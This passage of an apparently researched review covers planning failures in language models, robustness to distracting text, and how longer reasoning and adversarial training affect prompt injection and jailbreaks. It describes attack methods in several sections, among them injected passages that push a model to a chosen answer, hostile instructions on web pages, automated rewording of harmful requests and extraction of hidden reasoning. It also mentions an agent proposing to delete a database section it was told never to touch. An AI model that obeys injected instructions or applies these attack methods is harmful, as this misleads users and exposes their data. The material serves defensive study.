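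Sinha and colleagues argue that these are failures to carry out a plan, since the models follow the right plan for many moves before going wrong. Apple found that giving models the solution algorithm did not help, which supports this view, at least for the Tower of Hanoi.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They avoided the output limit on the Tower of Hanoi by asking for only a few moves at a time, starting from the current position, but the model still failed at around eight discs. Two copies of the model working together did worse and began to struggle at four discs. In most of these runs the copies made no illegal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal, so a count of rule violations would miss the failure.

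In River Crossing, the same model reliably moved 100 pairs with a boat that holds four, which can take 200 moves. It had much more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues attribute the difficulty to how few sequences of moves solve those puzzles. If compounding errors were the cause, the puzzles with more pairs would be harder, because they need far more moves. Gemini also had little trouble with the puzzles that use a boat for two. These include the three-pair puzzle, which takes only 11 moves and which the older Claude model Apple tested had failed to solve months earlier.

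Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, call the collapse an "agentic gap", because models get past it when they can use tools. A model can write a short program that prints all 255 moves of an eight-disc Tower of Hanoi solution, instead of generating each move itself and risking an error each time. Shojaee and colleagues object that tools would hide the ability they wanted to measure. Performance with tools is more relevant for forecasting what agents can do, but less informative about whether reasoning and planning share a cause, because the program does the part that the model found hard.

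### Short-sighted choices and looking ahead

Some plans fail because the first step looks good but earns little later. Suppose one action earns 5 points now and nothing later, while another earns 1 point now and 100 later. An agent that always takes the highest immediate score will choose the first, however accurately it reads the scores. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that such an agent's loss can be arbitrarily large. Beam search, which keeps several of the best-scoring partial plans, can fail too, because it drops the best first step if enough others score higher. In some of these problems, looking one step further ahead is enough to find the best plan.

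The researchers tested this with questions that require an agent to follow a chain of links through a network of facts. Each question came with a section of the network that contained a correct path. They changed only how the agent chose between steps, keeping the model and its scoring of steps the same. Their method, FLARE, simulates several possible continuations, usually three steps deep, and uses the outcomes to re-evaluate the first step. It then takes one step and plans again. They also set traps, which were first steps that scored well but led to bad outcomes.

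| Method | Chose a trap at the first step | Average position of first error | Recovered after first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best immediate score | 55.6% | Step 1.6 | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | Step 2.0 | 11.4% |
| Simple lookahead | 23.6% | Step 2.8 | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | Step 3.2 | 29.7% |

When the researchers forced a correct first step, all the methods performed about equally well, and when they forced a trap, all of them failed. The early choice was therefore a cause of later failure, not just a sign of a weak agent. On the hardest set of questions, FLARE raised average accuracy from 59.8% to 71.8%. In five of six comparisons, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters using FLARE beat GPT-4o, a much stronger model, when GPT-4o chose one step at a time. Better search can make up for weaker reasoning, though FLARE uses more computation for each decision. Even with FLARE, about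 70% of first errors still led to failure.

Wang, Wu and colleagues conclude from these results that planning "cannot be reduced to step-wise reasoning". That conclusion depends on treating reasoning as choosing whichever next step looks best, but a model with a long chain of thought can consider later consequences before it acts. In their test of simulated household tasks, an ordinary step-by-step agent succeeded 61.3% of the time, FLARE 77.8%, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting 77.4%. Looking ahead is a distinct requirement, but developers may be able to meet it by training a model to reason. The main experiments also used Llama and GPT-4o models that are several generations old.

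A much smaller model shows that short-sightedness can occur even on a very short task. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small GPT on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles into order. It solved 99.9% of randomly scrambled puzzles, which often take dozens of moves. But it failed a puzzle one move from completion, and it kept moving the tiles when they were already in order. Random scrambling almost never produces such easy positions, so this is a case of distribution shift. An agent that tried each legal move and compared the result with the goal would solve the one-move puzzle immediately. Bhatia's model only imitated solutions, so its failure is weak evidence about large models trained to reason.

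### Current models on formal planning tests

Formal planning tests used to provide some of the best evidence that language models cannot plan. Each task lists the objects, the starting state, the goal, and what every action requires and changes. For example, a truck can drive only between connected cities. A program then checks whether the proposed plan reaches the goal. Programs called classical planners have long solved such tasks by systematic search, but early language models failed even simple ones. According to Marcus, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati was perhaps the first to show that a reasoning model, OpenAI's o1, had the kind of weakness that Apple later reported.

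The general claim does not hold for newer models. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested language models and classical planners on 360 new tasks in eight domains from a 2023 planning competition. The language models had no tools, and each classical planner had 30 minutes per task. A second version of the tasks replaced all meaningful names with random strings. A 2026 update added Gemini 3.1 Pro.

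| System | Tasks solved, ordinary names | Tasks solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best classical planner | 234 | 234 |

The models produced valid plans of more than 200 steps, and one of GPT-5's had 1,729. By the compounding formula, a model needs 99.96% accuracy per step to have a 50% chance of getting 1,729 steps right in a row. The block-stacking tasks in PlanBench, an older test, have at most 5 blocks, and each can be solved in 16 steps or fewer.

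Even with random names, Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised familiar puzzles from their structure, so its training data may have helped. But in the four of eight domains it did not recognise, it solved only seven fewer tasks than with ordinary names, so memory of known puzzles can't explain most of its success.

Its uneven results suggest that it handles repetition better than search. It solved all 45 tasks in Spanner, a domain with repetitive action patterns, but only 16 of 45 in Rovers, where one classical planner solved 34. In Blocksworld it often moved every block to the table and built the goal from scratch, which works for any arrangement but may take more moves than necessary. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, and they note that classical planners are still decisively better at finding the shortest one. Classical planners also use far less computation.

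Corrêa and colleagues think the jump in planning ability from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 probably came from training on problems that require reasoning. If so, it supports the view that planning depends on reasoning but not the reverse. But OpenAI may have changed much else between the two models, and the reasoning problems may have included planning puzzles.

Recent models differ considerably in how well they plan without outside search. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) describes a system in which language models translate a task into a formal description and a classical planner then solves it. On PlanBench, Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% of tasks with or without this system. GPT-5.4 did much better with the system than alone, reaching 100% in three of the four domains, and GPT-5 mini improved from 76.6% to 91.6%.

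### Which failures need more than better reasoning

Formal tests describe the whole world in advance, and nothing unexpected happens. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, studied agents in less predictable settings: websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They lengthened tasks by adding necessary steps or combining several tasks, collected more than 3,100 attempts, and sorted the failures into seven categories:

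| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Environment | The agent does not notice that a command failed |
| Instruction | It overlooks a condition in the user's request |
| Planning error | It deletes a backup before the data transfer is complete |
| Accumulated errors | It builds later results on a faulty table |
| False assumption | It invents a database column without checking |
| Forgetting | It ignores an early instruction that is still in its context |
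| Memory limit | It loses information that no longer fits in its context |

The first four categories accounted for 72.5% of failures, but only one of the four concerns a bad choice of plan, and a single failure can belong to several categories. An AI judge assigned the labels. On a sample of 40 failures, it agreed closely with a human annotator (a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement). Two human experts agreed less closely with each other, at 0.61.

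In the operating-system and database tasks, success rates held fairly steady at first and then dropped sharply as tasks grew longer. If the chance of failure had been constant at each stage, the largest drops would have come at the beginning, so something other than independent errors was probably involved. Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude that stronger models alone are unlikely to solve the problem. Their experiment can't establish this because it compared only GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have surpassed, and didn't vary a model's size or reasoning while keeping the rest of the system fixed.

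Mistakes in carrying out a known procedure are the clearest example of reasoning errors repeated over many steps. They include errors in keeping a running total and part of the collapse on Tower of Hanoi. Models can complete longer tasks when they are more accurate at each step, and reasoning before answering has already produced large gains.

An agent that makes fewer mistakes has fewer that can lead to further errors, but how far a mistake spreads also depends on what the agent sees of its own past. Sinha and colleagues reviewed published failures of older agents and judged that about 20% to 48%, depending on the test, resembled self-conditioning. Reasoning removed the effect in their adding task, but these experiments don't show that it does so when an agent's earlier mistakes have changed the files or web pages it is working with.

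Avoiding short-sighted choices requires search, because an agent can read every immediate score correctly and still choose the wrong path. The search can take place in separate software or in the model's own chain of thought. Formal tests suggest that training models to reason now gives them much of this ability when the rules and starting state are fully known. The old claim that language models cannot plan is wrong for such tasks, although classical search still works better on some of them.

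Memory is harder to assess. In one of the taxonomy's examples, a user tells an agent never to touch the payments section of a database, and much later the agent proposes deleting part of it. The agent may reason well about everything it is attending to. Better reasoning would help only if it made the agent return to the early instruction. Software that shows the agent a separate list of constraints before every action could help even if the agent's reasoning did not improve. Wang, Bai and colleagues recommend memory systems of this kind but did not test one.

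Recovery has the weakest evidence for current models. In the household tasks, a search method that committed to a whole plan succeeded 73.5% of the time, compared with 77.8% for FLARE, which replanned after each step. This suggests revising a plan helps, but the two methods may have differed in other ways. Corrêa and colleagues' tests don't measure recovery, because the model submits one complete plan and never has to respond when a step goes wrong.

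## Experiments with misleading inputs and longer reasoning

If resistance to attack depends on reasoning, models that reason well should ignore irrelevant or deceptive text, and a model should become harder to attack when it reasons for longer. Researchers have tested the first prediction by adding misleading text to ordinary questions, and the second by attacking the same model at several levels of inference-time compute.

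A model can be misled in several ways, which test different abilities:

| Input | Who wrote the misleading text | The model fails if it |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental distraction | Someone who was not trying to cause a mistake | Gives a wrong answer |
| Deliberately misleading question | Someone who looked for wording that causes mistakes | Gives a wrong answer |
| Prompt injection | Someone who can write in material the model reads | Follows that person's instructions |
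| Jailbreak | The user | Gives help it should refuse |

In Ren and colleagues' comparison, more capable models handled altered questions better but were no better at resisting jailbreaks. Prompt injection poses a further problem because the model has to follow instructions from some sources and not others.

### Irrelevant clauses in school mathematics

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made templates from 100 questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by replacing the names and numbers with blanks. They then filled each template in 50 ways. Most of the 25 models tested did worse on the new versions than on the originals, perhaps because the originals were in the models' training data. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede in an appendix that the drops are not statistically significant under the test their critics prefer.

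Adding an irrelevant clause had a much larger effect. Suppose a baker makes 40 rolls in the morning and 25 in the afternoon, and six of the afternoon rolls are darker than the others. The baker has made 65 rolls, but many models would subtract the six dark ones and answer 59. The table shows the percentage of questions each of four models answered correctly, including on harder versions with two extra clauses that do affect the answer.

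| Model | Standard version | Two relevant clauses added | One irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did as well on the harder questions as on the standard ones, but its score fell 15 points when an irrelevant clause was added. Handling harder questions and ignoring distractions were therefore partly separate skills. Reasoning training may have helped with distractions, since GPT-4o, which lacked it, fell 32 points. But o1-mini also had reasoning training, and its score fell 29 points.

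Some of the clauses could also confuse a person. One question describes a purchase of loaves and muffins, and asks how much more the loaves cost than the muffins if the buyer plans to donate some of each. Mirzadeh and colleagues count the donation as irrelevant, but a reader could reasonably leave the donated items out of the calculation.

Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, traced where such errors begin inside Llama-3.3-70B, an older open-weight model. The model first discards the details of the story, then selects the operations, then brings in the numbers and finally calculates. Irrelevant clauses disrupted the selection of operations. In the baker's problem, the mistake would be to subtract at all, even if the arithmetic were correct.

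Qu and Gomes traced this choice to a small set of the model's components. Strengthening some of them corrected about half the failures, while disabling them ruined its performance on problems it normally solves. The model uses the same components to solve ordinary problems and to ignore distractions, which suggests that reasoning and robustness are closely linked in this case.

### Searching for text that misleads

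In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) searched for text that would mislead a particular model. They had one language model propose changes to mathematics problems and revise them up to 20 times, testing each version on DeepSeek V3, a cheap model without reasoning training. They found misleading versions of 574 out of 1,618 problems, and 114 of these also misled DeepSeek R1, a stronger reasoning model. However, when the researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, only about 60% had kept the problem's original meaning.

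The researchers took three additions from the genuine successes that could be added to any problem: some general financial advice, a fact about cats, and a question that hints at a wrong number. They report that R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%. But the 4.5% figure counts a problem as an error if any of the three additions misled the model. If 1.5% is the error rate for a single try, three independent tries would produce at least one error about 4.4% of the time even if the additions had no effect.

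The hint doubled R1's errors and the financial advice raised them by 70%, but the fact about cats made no difference. The additions also made R1's responses more than one and a half times as long in 28% of cases, so an attacker could raise the cost of running a model without making it give a wrong answer.

### Distraction in newer models

By 2026, irrelevant text barely changed the average scores of the strongest models. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of meaningless text before questions from four tests. GPT-5.5's accuracy changed by at most 0.9 percentage points on any test, and GPT-5.4's by at most 2.1.

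Accuracy on individual questions changed more than these averages. Suppose a model gets one question right 80% of the time and another 50%, and the meaningless text swaps the two rates. The average is still 65%, but both questions have changed by 30 points. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, GPT-5.4 lost 26 points on the tenth of questions that the text harmed most, after a correction for chance. GPT-5.5 lost 10 and the older GPT-4.1 lost 20, so newer models were not always more stable. These models answered without reasoning first. More reasoning reduced the instability but did not eliminate it.

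The meaningless text also lowered accuracy on different questions in different models. On MMLU-Pro, the question-by-question changes in accuracy had an average correlation of zero between models. If the text had made certain questions harder to understand, accuracy should have fallen on the same questions in every model. Zhang and colleagues found that the changes tended to be larger on questions where a model's answer was already uncertain.

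*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested models on disguised problems from AIME, a difficult math competition for American school students. The researchers reversed words, mixed two problems together or wrote the text around the edge of a rectangle, and always told the model how to recover the original. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 did well. Open-weight models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average, and some failed completely on certain disguises.

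Claude Opus 4.6 refused to answer many of the disguised problems. Attackers also disguise text to get harmful requests past a model's training, so these refusals may be a side effect of defences against jailbreaks. If so, they show a trade-off between resisting attacks and solving problems.

Longer reasoning can become a distraction. Golikov and colleagues openly asked models to solve several unrelated problems in a single response. Open-weight models with 7 billion to 120 billion parameters became less accurate on the last problem as the number of earlier problems grew. The researchers suggest that earlier reasoning draws a model's attention away from the current problem, and that models should periodically clear that reasoning.

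A model may also have to recover from a mistake in its own reasoning. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) reports that planting a mathematical error in the intermediate steps reduced accuracy by 18% on average. The smallest models lost more than half their accuracy, but GPT-5.2 lost only 7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost none. Stronger models were much better at noticing or working around the error.

One result suggests that reasoning can make distraction worse. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) added typing errors to questions. GPT-5.4 did about equally well on clean questions with and without reasoning, but typing errors lowered its score more when it was reasoning, with an average loss of 14.7 points. Each set had only 100 questions, so a score of around 80% is uncertain by about 8 points in either direction.

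Models from 2026 therefore still make these mistakes, although the best of them rarely lose much accuracy on average. The studies only cover models up to about GPT-5.5, so they do not show whether the GPT-6 models attacked in Gray Swan's November competition are more stable.

### More reasoning against attacks

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested whether longer reasoning also protects models from deliberate attacks. They attacked o1-preview and o1-mini at several levels of reasoning effort. They did not train the models to resist the attacks in these tasks or tell them what form the attacks would take.

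In the mathematics tasks, the researchers let the attacker write almost anything inside a marked passage and told the model to ignore that passage. The attacker won if the model answered 42, added one to the right answer or multiplied it by seven. In a browsing task, the model had to find a fact on a web page that also contained the attacker's instructions to output a particular word. Both kinds of task resemble prompt injection, because the attacker controls only part of what the model reads.

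The attackers filled the passage with examples of the behaviour they wanted, or had a second language model make up to 25 attempts, learning from its failures. Attackers with access to the model's weights could also adjust the numbers that represent text inside the model.

In the mathematics tasks, the success rate of attackers who filled the passage with examples fell towards zero as reasoning increased, however long the passage was. In the browsing task, the rate reached zero in most settings. In some tasks, attackers succeeded more often at first as reasoning increased, probably because a model that hardly reasons cannot carry out an attacker's more complicated instructions. Longer reasoning also helped in nearly all the tests where attackers had the weights, but attackers who could change the numbers freely still succeeded almost every time.

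Longer reasoning helped less against human attackers. Forty testers tried to get o1-preview to produce forbidden content, such as extremist material, without knowing how much it was reasoning. On average, they needed 11 attempts per success at the lowest of five effort levels, about 16 at each of the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. The researchers then tried the successful prompts at the other effort levels. The prompts worked 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest, with almost no difference among the top three.

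Longer reasoning helped least when the rules were ambiguous. In one test, an automated attacker reworded requests for harmful help until they showed no harmful intent. The attacker usually succeeded within a few attempts, however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the rules the model had learned and the program that graded its answers. An answer with general information about a crime might be acceptable under the model's rules but still count as a success for the attacker. They compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law better with more time but cannot close a loophole in it.

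Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less, which left it easier to attack. The same prompt was less effective on o1-preview. At every effort level except the lowest, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in typical cases. The model may have been stuck in an unproductive loop, or these may have been the hardest cases. Setting a higher effort level still made the model safer on average.

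### When the reasoning itself can do harm

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the test with 12 smaller open-weight models. They set the length of reasoning directly, between 100 and 16,000 tokens. If a model reached the limit, they made it answer, and if it stopped early, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue.

Longer reasoning improved resistance to two kinds of attack when only the final answer counted. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of injected instructions with the shortest reasoning and 75% with the longest. The share of attempts in which it protected a secret contained in its instructions also rose, from about 60% to 80%. Wu and colleagues credit much of this improvement to their prompts, which told the models not to follow instructions in the data. Longer reasoning hardly changed how often models refused harmful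 requests. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of them at every reasoning length.

Wu and colleagues then counted any forbidden material in the reasoning as a failure, regardless of the final answer, and the result reversed. R1-Qwen-14B's score against prompt injection fell from about 90% with 100 tokens of reasoning to below 20% with 16,000. Its score for keeping secrets fell by about 60%.

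This reversal comes partly from how failure is measured. Small chances add up over a long text, as they do over an attacker's repeated attempts. If each token has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing something forbidden, the chance that at least one does so is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. Even if these chances are not independent, extending a text can only add places for forbidden material to appear. The measure can also count a model as failing when it mentions an injected instruction and then rejects it.

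Whether this matters depends on what the attacker wants. Wu and colleagues accept that it usually matters little for prompt injection, because the attacker needs the model to act on the injected instruction. But a secret that appears in visible reasoning has already leaked, and dangerous instructions are as usable there as in a final answer. Hiding the reasoning helps, but participants in a Gray Swan competition extracted hidden reasoning from o1-preview and o1-mini.

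The risk also remains when a model can use tools while it reasons, because it might, for instance, send an email before it has finished considering whether it should. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling models that they could call tools while reasoning. As the reasoning limit rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens, the share of attacks that Phi-4-reasoning resisted fell from 100% to about 87%. The models had no real tools, so this is only preliminary evidence about working agents.

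### Images that the model misreads

The third exception in OpenAI's tests was images that attackers had altered to make models misclassify them. o1 still got 39% of these wrong at the highest reasoning effort, compared with 46% at the start. McDonald and colleagues hypothesize that reasoning helps more when an attacked input resembles a model's training data, and they tested this on models with different amounts of adversarial training. The table shows how often three related models classified 200 pictures correctly without and with a chain of thought.

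| Model | Adversarial training | Original pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | None | 69.5% → 82.0% | 38.0% → 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA-1.5 | Light | 61.5% → 71.0% | 56.0% → 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA-1.5 | Extensive | 62.0% → 72.5% | 62.0% → 73.0% |

A chain of thought added 11 points on altered pictures for the most robust model and 6.5 for the one without adversarial training. The test used only 200 pictures, so the difference between those gains could be due to chance.

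A stronger attack, in which the attacker had the model's weights and adjusted a picture step by step until the model named a chosen wrong shape, gave clearer results. As a simple way to use more computation, the researchers gave the model a correct description of the picture, told it to trust the description over the picture, and repeated the description five times. This raised the average number of steps the attacker needed from 25 to 63 for Delta2-LLaVA, but only from 6 to 7 for ordinary LLaVA.

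The lightly trained model also benefited when the attacker could make only smaller changes, which fits the hypothesis because those pictures are closer to its training data. Because repeating a description is not reasoning, McDonald and colleagues also tested InternVL 3.5, a model trained to reason at length. Longer reasoning gave it little protection at first, but substantially more after they made the part that processes images more robust.

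A larger model was not a substitute for adversarial training. When Llama-3.2-Vision-90B used a chain of thought, its accuracy on altered pictures rose only from 27.0% to 27.5%. However, with a chain of thought, both adversarially trained LLaVA models were about 10 points less accurate on the original pictures than the ordinary one.

### How far robustness depends on reasoning

Together, the experiments suggest that longer reasoning mainly helps a model apply a rule it already has. According to Zaremba and colleagues, a model can stay safe under attack only if someone has written adequate rules and the model knows them, can distinguish the parts of its input, and can apply the rules to unfamiliar cases. They argue that extra reasoning helps the model apply the rules, but do not claim that it meets the other requirements.

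The software-repair agent described earlier finds a stranger's comment asking for the stored passwords. If its developer has told it to treat comments as information rather than instructions, more reasoning makes it more likely to remember and apply that rule. Without such a rule, or a way to tell who wrote the comment, it may reason at length and still guess wrong. If the request is in an altered screenshot that it misreads, it reasons from false information. If it can send messages while still reasoning, it may leak the passwords before reaching the right conclusion.

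Wu and colleagues' reversal is compatible with OpenAI's results, because the final answers of the models they tested became safer or stayed about as safe. Both studies found that longer reasoning does little to stop a model from answering harmful requests when it is unclear what the model should refuse. McDonald and colleagues explain why the pictures were an exception, but most of their evidence comes from smaller models and attacks on images, so their explanation is less certain to apply to text attacks on the largest models.

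This is evidence that robustness depends on reasoning to a limited extent, and not the other way round. Comparisons between released models cannot separate the effect of reasoning from the effects of everything else a developer did, but here the researchers changed only how long the same model reasoned. In principle, extra computation could make a model more robust for some reason other than better reasoning. However, in one of OpenAI's transcripts, the model considers answering 42 as the attacker wants, recalls that it should ignore the marked passage, and then works out the multiplication correctly. In that case, at least, the reasoning seems to have stopped the attack.

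There is less evidence of a dependence in the other direction. McDonald and colleagues' robust models were worse at classifying ordinary pictures, but that tests vision more than reasoning.

Resistance to misleading inputs probably depends most on reasoning when the distraction is accidental, because ignoring an irrelevant clause is part of solving the problem. Deliberately misleading questions also require the model to ignore the misleading part, but an attacker can keep searching for wording that works.

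Reasoning can help a great deal against prompt injection if the model has a clear rule about whose instructions to follow. It helps less against jailbreaks, where the model has to infer the purpose of a request and the attacker can disguise it. The doubling in the number of attempts that human testers needed is useful but small compared with the 40-fold increase in expert time that UK AISI measured between two models and attributed mainly to targeted work on defences. Better reasoning can also help the attacker. The automated attacker in OpenAI's experiments was a small reasoning model.

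## Training on one capability and measuring the others

Changing how long a model reasons doesn't change its weights, so it can't show whether learning one capability also improves another. To find that out, researchers have to train a model on one capability and test it on the others.

An experiment that trains a model on one capability and measures the others can start with two copies of the same model and change only what one of them learns, unlike a comparison of released models. A later difference between the copies can then be traced to that training.

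The comparison copy matters because developers usually improve many things at once. Suppose a model scores 80 on a reasoning test, and its successor, which was also trained to resist attacks, scores 84. If the successor would have scored 86 without that training, the training lowered its score by 2 points, but anyone who compares the two releases sees a gain of 4. Both copies also need the same amount of training computation, or one may do better because it trained for longer. Researchers then have to test reasoning, performance on long tasks and resistance to attack, and check that the model is still useful. None of the experiments described here meets all these conditions.

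### From mathematics to other subjects

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li et al., 2025) compared more than 20 open-weight reasoning models. Most of those that had become good at mathematics had not improved as much in other subjects. Models trained by reinforcement learning carried over more of their gains than models trained by imitation, which often got worse at tasks that need little reasoning.

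Those models differed in many ways, so the researchers also trained copies of a single model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems. Two copies learned to imitate correct solutions by a larger model, one from long chains of thought and the other from short solutions. The researchers trained a third copy with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when a solution it wrote reached the right final answer. The table shows the percentage each copy got right.

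| Test | Before training | Imitating short solutions | Imitating long solutions | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 32.3 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 42.6 | 48.7 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 23.5 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Questions about planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 69.3 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 41.4 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

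Reinforcement learning and imitating long solutions raised mathematics scores by similar amounts, but programming scores rose 11 points after reinforcement learning and fell 8 points after imitation. Whether a gain in mathematics carries over to programming therefore depends heavily on the training method.

Much of the jump in planning scores may come from learning to answer questions at all, because a base model often fails to answer in the form a test expects. The copy that imitated short solutions had the highest planning score but hardly improved in mathematics, so the scores probably don't show that mathematics training teaches planning. ACPBench also asks short questions about plans, such as whether an action is possible in a given situation, and doesn't require a model to carry out a long task.

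This one test also distorts the measure that Huan and colleagues use to summarise transfer:

transferability index = 100 × (average relative gain on other tests) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

The index for other kinds of reasoning is about 740 for the copy that imitated short solutions and 80 for the copy trained with reinforcement learning. By this measure, the copy that is weakest at mathematics would show the most transfer. Without the planning test, the index is about 15 for the reinforcement learning copy and close to zero for the copy that imitated long solutions. Some transfer remains, but it is much smaller than the gain in mathematics.

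Reinforcement learning may transfer better because it works on text the model already tends to write. Imitation pushes the model towards another model's wording, whether or not that wording helps solve the problem. Huan and colleagues measured how far each copy's next-word probabilities had moved from the original model's, and found much less movement after reinforcement learning. On mathematics problems, reinforcement learning shifted logical connectives such as "But" and "So" the most, while imitation also shifted many words unrelated to the task.

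A second measure, how far the model's internal representations moved, fits this explanation less well. On tasks that need little reasoning, the representations moved about as far after reinforcement learning (36.9) as after imitating long solutions (38.2), but average scores on those tasks rose by 7.5 points after reinforcement learning and fell by 24.6 points after imitation.

The copies learned from the same problems, but reinforcement learning probably used more computation because it makes a model attempt each problem many times. The tests included no attacks. The experiment is therefore evidence that training a model to reason in one subject can improve its reasoning in others, but not that it improves long-horizon planning or resistance to attack.

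### Training against an attacker

The largest experiment in the other direction, from robustness to capability, is OpenAI's work on GPT-Red, published in July 2026. OpenAI trained this model to find prompt injections and other attacks, and used it to make GPT-5.6 more robust.

An attacking model and several defending models train together. In each round, the defender works on an ordinary task, such as using web search to answer a question, and the attacker writes part of what the defender reads. The attacker gets a reward if it makes the defender do something forbidden. In prompt-injection tasks, the defender gets a reward if it resists the attack and completes the original task. As the defenders improve, the attacker has to find better attacks, which give the defenders harder practice.

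Rewarding the defender for finishing its task is important, because a defender rewarded only for resisting attacks could learn to refuse the task or ignore everything it read. Using several defenders also matters, because in early runs with only one, attackers settled on a narrow class of attacks.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, using roughly as much computation as it uses for reinforcement learning on its recent GPT-5 models. It then included GPT-Red's attacks in the training of GPT-5.6, alongside ordinary capability tasks.

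A direct prompt injection is a message in the conversation that tries to override higher-priority instructions. According to OpenAI, GPT-Red's direct prompt injections work against GPT-5.6 Sol 0.05% of the time. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark for these attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol failed a sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier.

The tests on unfamiliar attacks better show whether the model learned a general skill. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of one set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also held back one set of tasks from each field used in training, and all agentic coding tasks. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests. These rates can't be compared directly with the 0.05% figure, because OpenAI chose attacks that had already succeeded against other models. They still show that resistance carried over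 to new tasks, where it was far from complete.

OpenAI also let GPT-Red attack GPT-5.6 in a copy of the competition that Dziemian and colleagues had studied. GPT-Red could revise its attacks after seeing how the model responded, and fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human attacks saved from the competition.

OpenAI reports that "all normal capabilities remain unaffected", based on tests of general capability and of whether the model refuses legitimate requests, but its announcement gives no scores for either. It also compares successive releases, and GPT-5.6 trained on many capability tasks at the same time, so other gains could hide a small loss from the attack training, as in the example of the model that scores 84 instead of 86. Several previous models are also poor baselines because earlier versions of GPT-Red contributed to their training.

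For a better comparison, a smaller experiment in the GPT-Red paper trained a smaller GPT-5-series defender against three kinds of attacker: a fixed model, a fixed model that could test its attacks on the defender first, and a model that kept learning. The defender that faced the learning attacker became the most robust to attacks outside its training. The quality of the attacks therefore affected robustness, but the experiment tested direct prompt injection and not reasoning or planning.

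General capability contributed indirectly to GPT-5.6's robustness. Without any special training, GPT-5.5 attacked about as well as human participants in a single attempt, and better when it could test its attacks first. GPT-Red, which was trained from GPT-5.5, broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of the competition's scenarios, compared with 13% for the human participants. More capable models can therefore provide better attacks to train on. Developers still have to run that training separately, but general progress makes it easier.

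### The safety tax

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Tax* that safety training made reasoning worse. They took s1.1-32B, a model that had learned to reason by imitating worked examples, and used the same method to train it to refuse harmful requests. They used two sets of 1,000 examples. One set, DirectRefusal, paired every harmful question with the same short piece of reasoning and a refusal. The other, SafeChain, had long and varied reasoning.

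| Stage of training | Average reasoning score (%) | Harmful questions answered harmfully (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Then DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Then SafeChain instead | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Reasoning training came with a large rise in harmful answers. Harmful answers also rose in two other models built from the same starting point, to 50.7% and 29.5%. These results suggest that better reasoning does not by itself make a model safer. However, the test used harmful questions with no attempt to trick the model, so it measured willingness to refuse more than resistance to attack.

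Training a model to imitate a larger one may be part of the cause. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a comparison of 32 models, found that this may systematically weaken safety. But the three safest models in the comparison were all reasoning models, so reasoning training itself doesn't have to make a model less safe.

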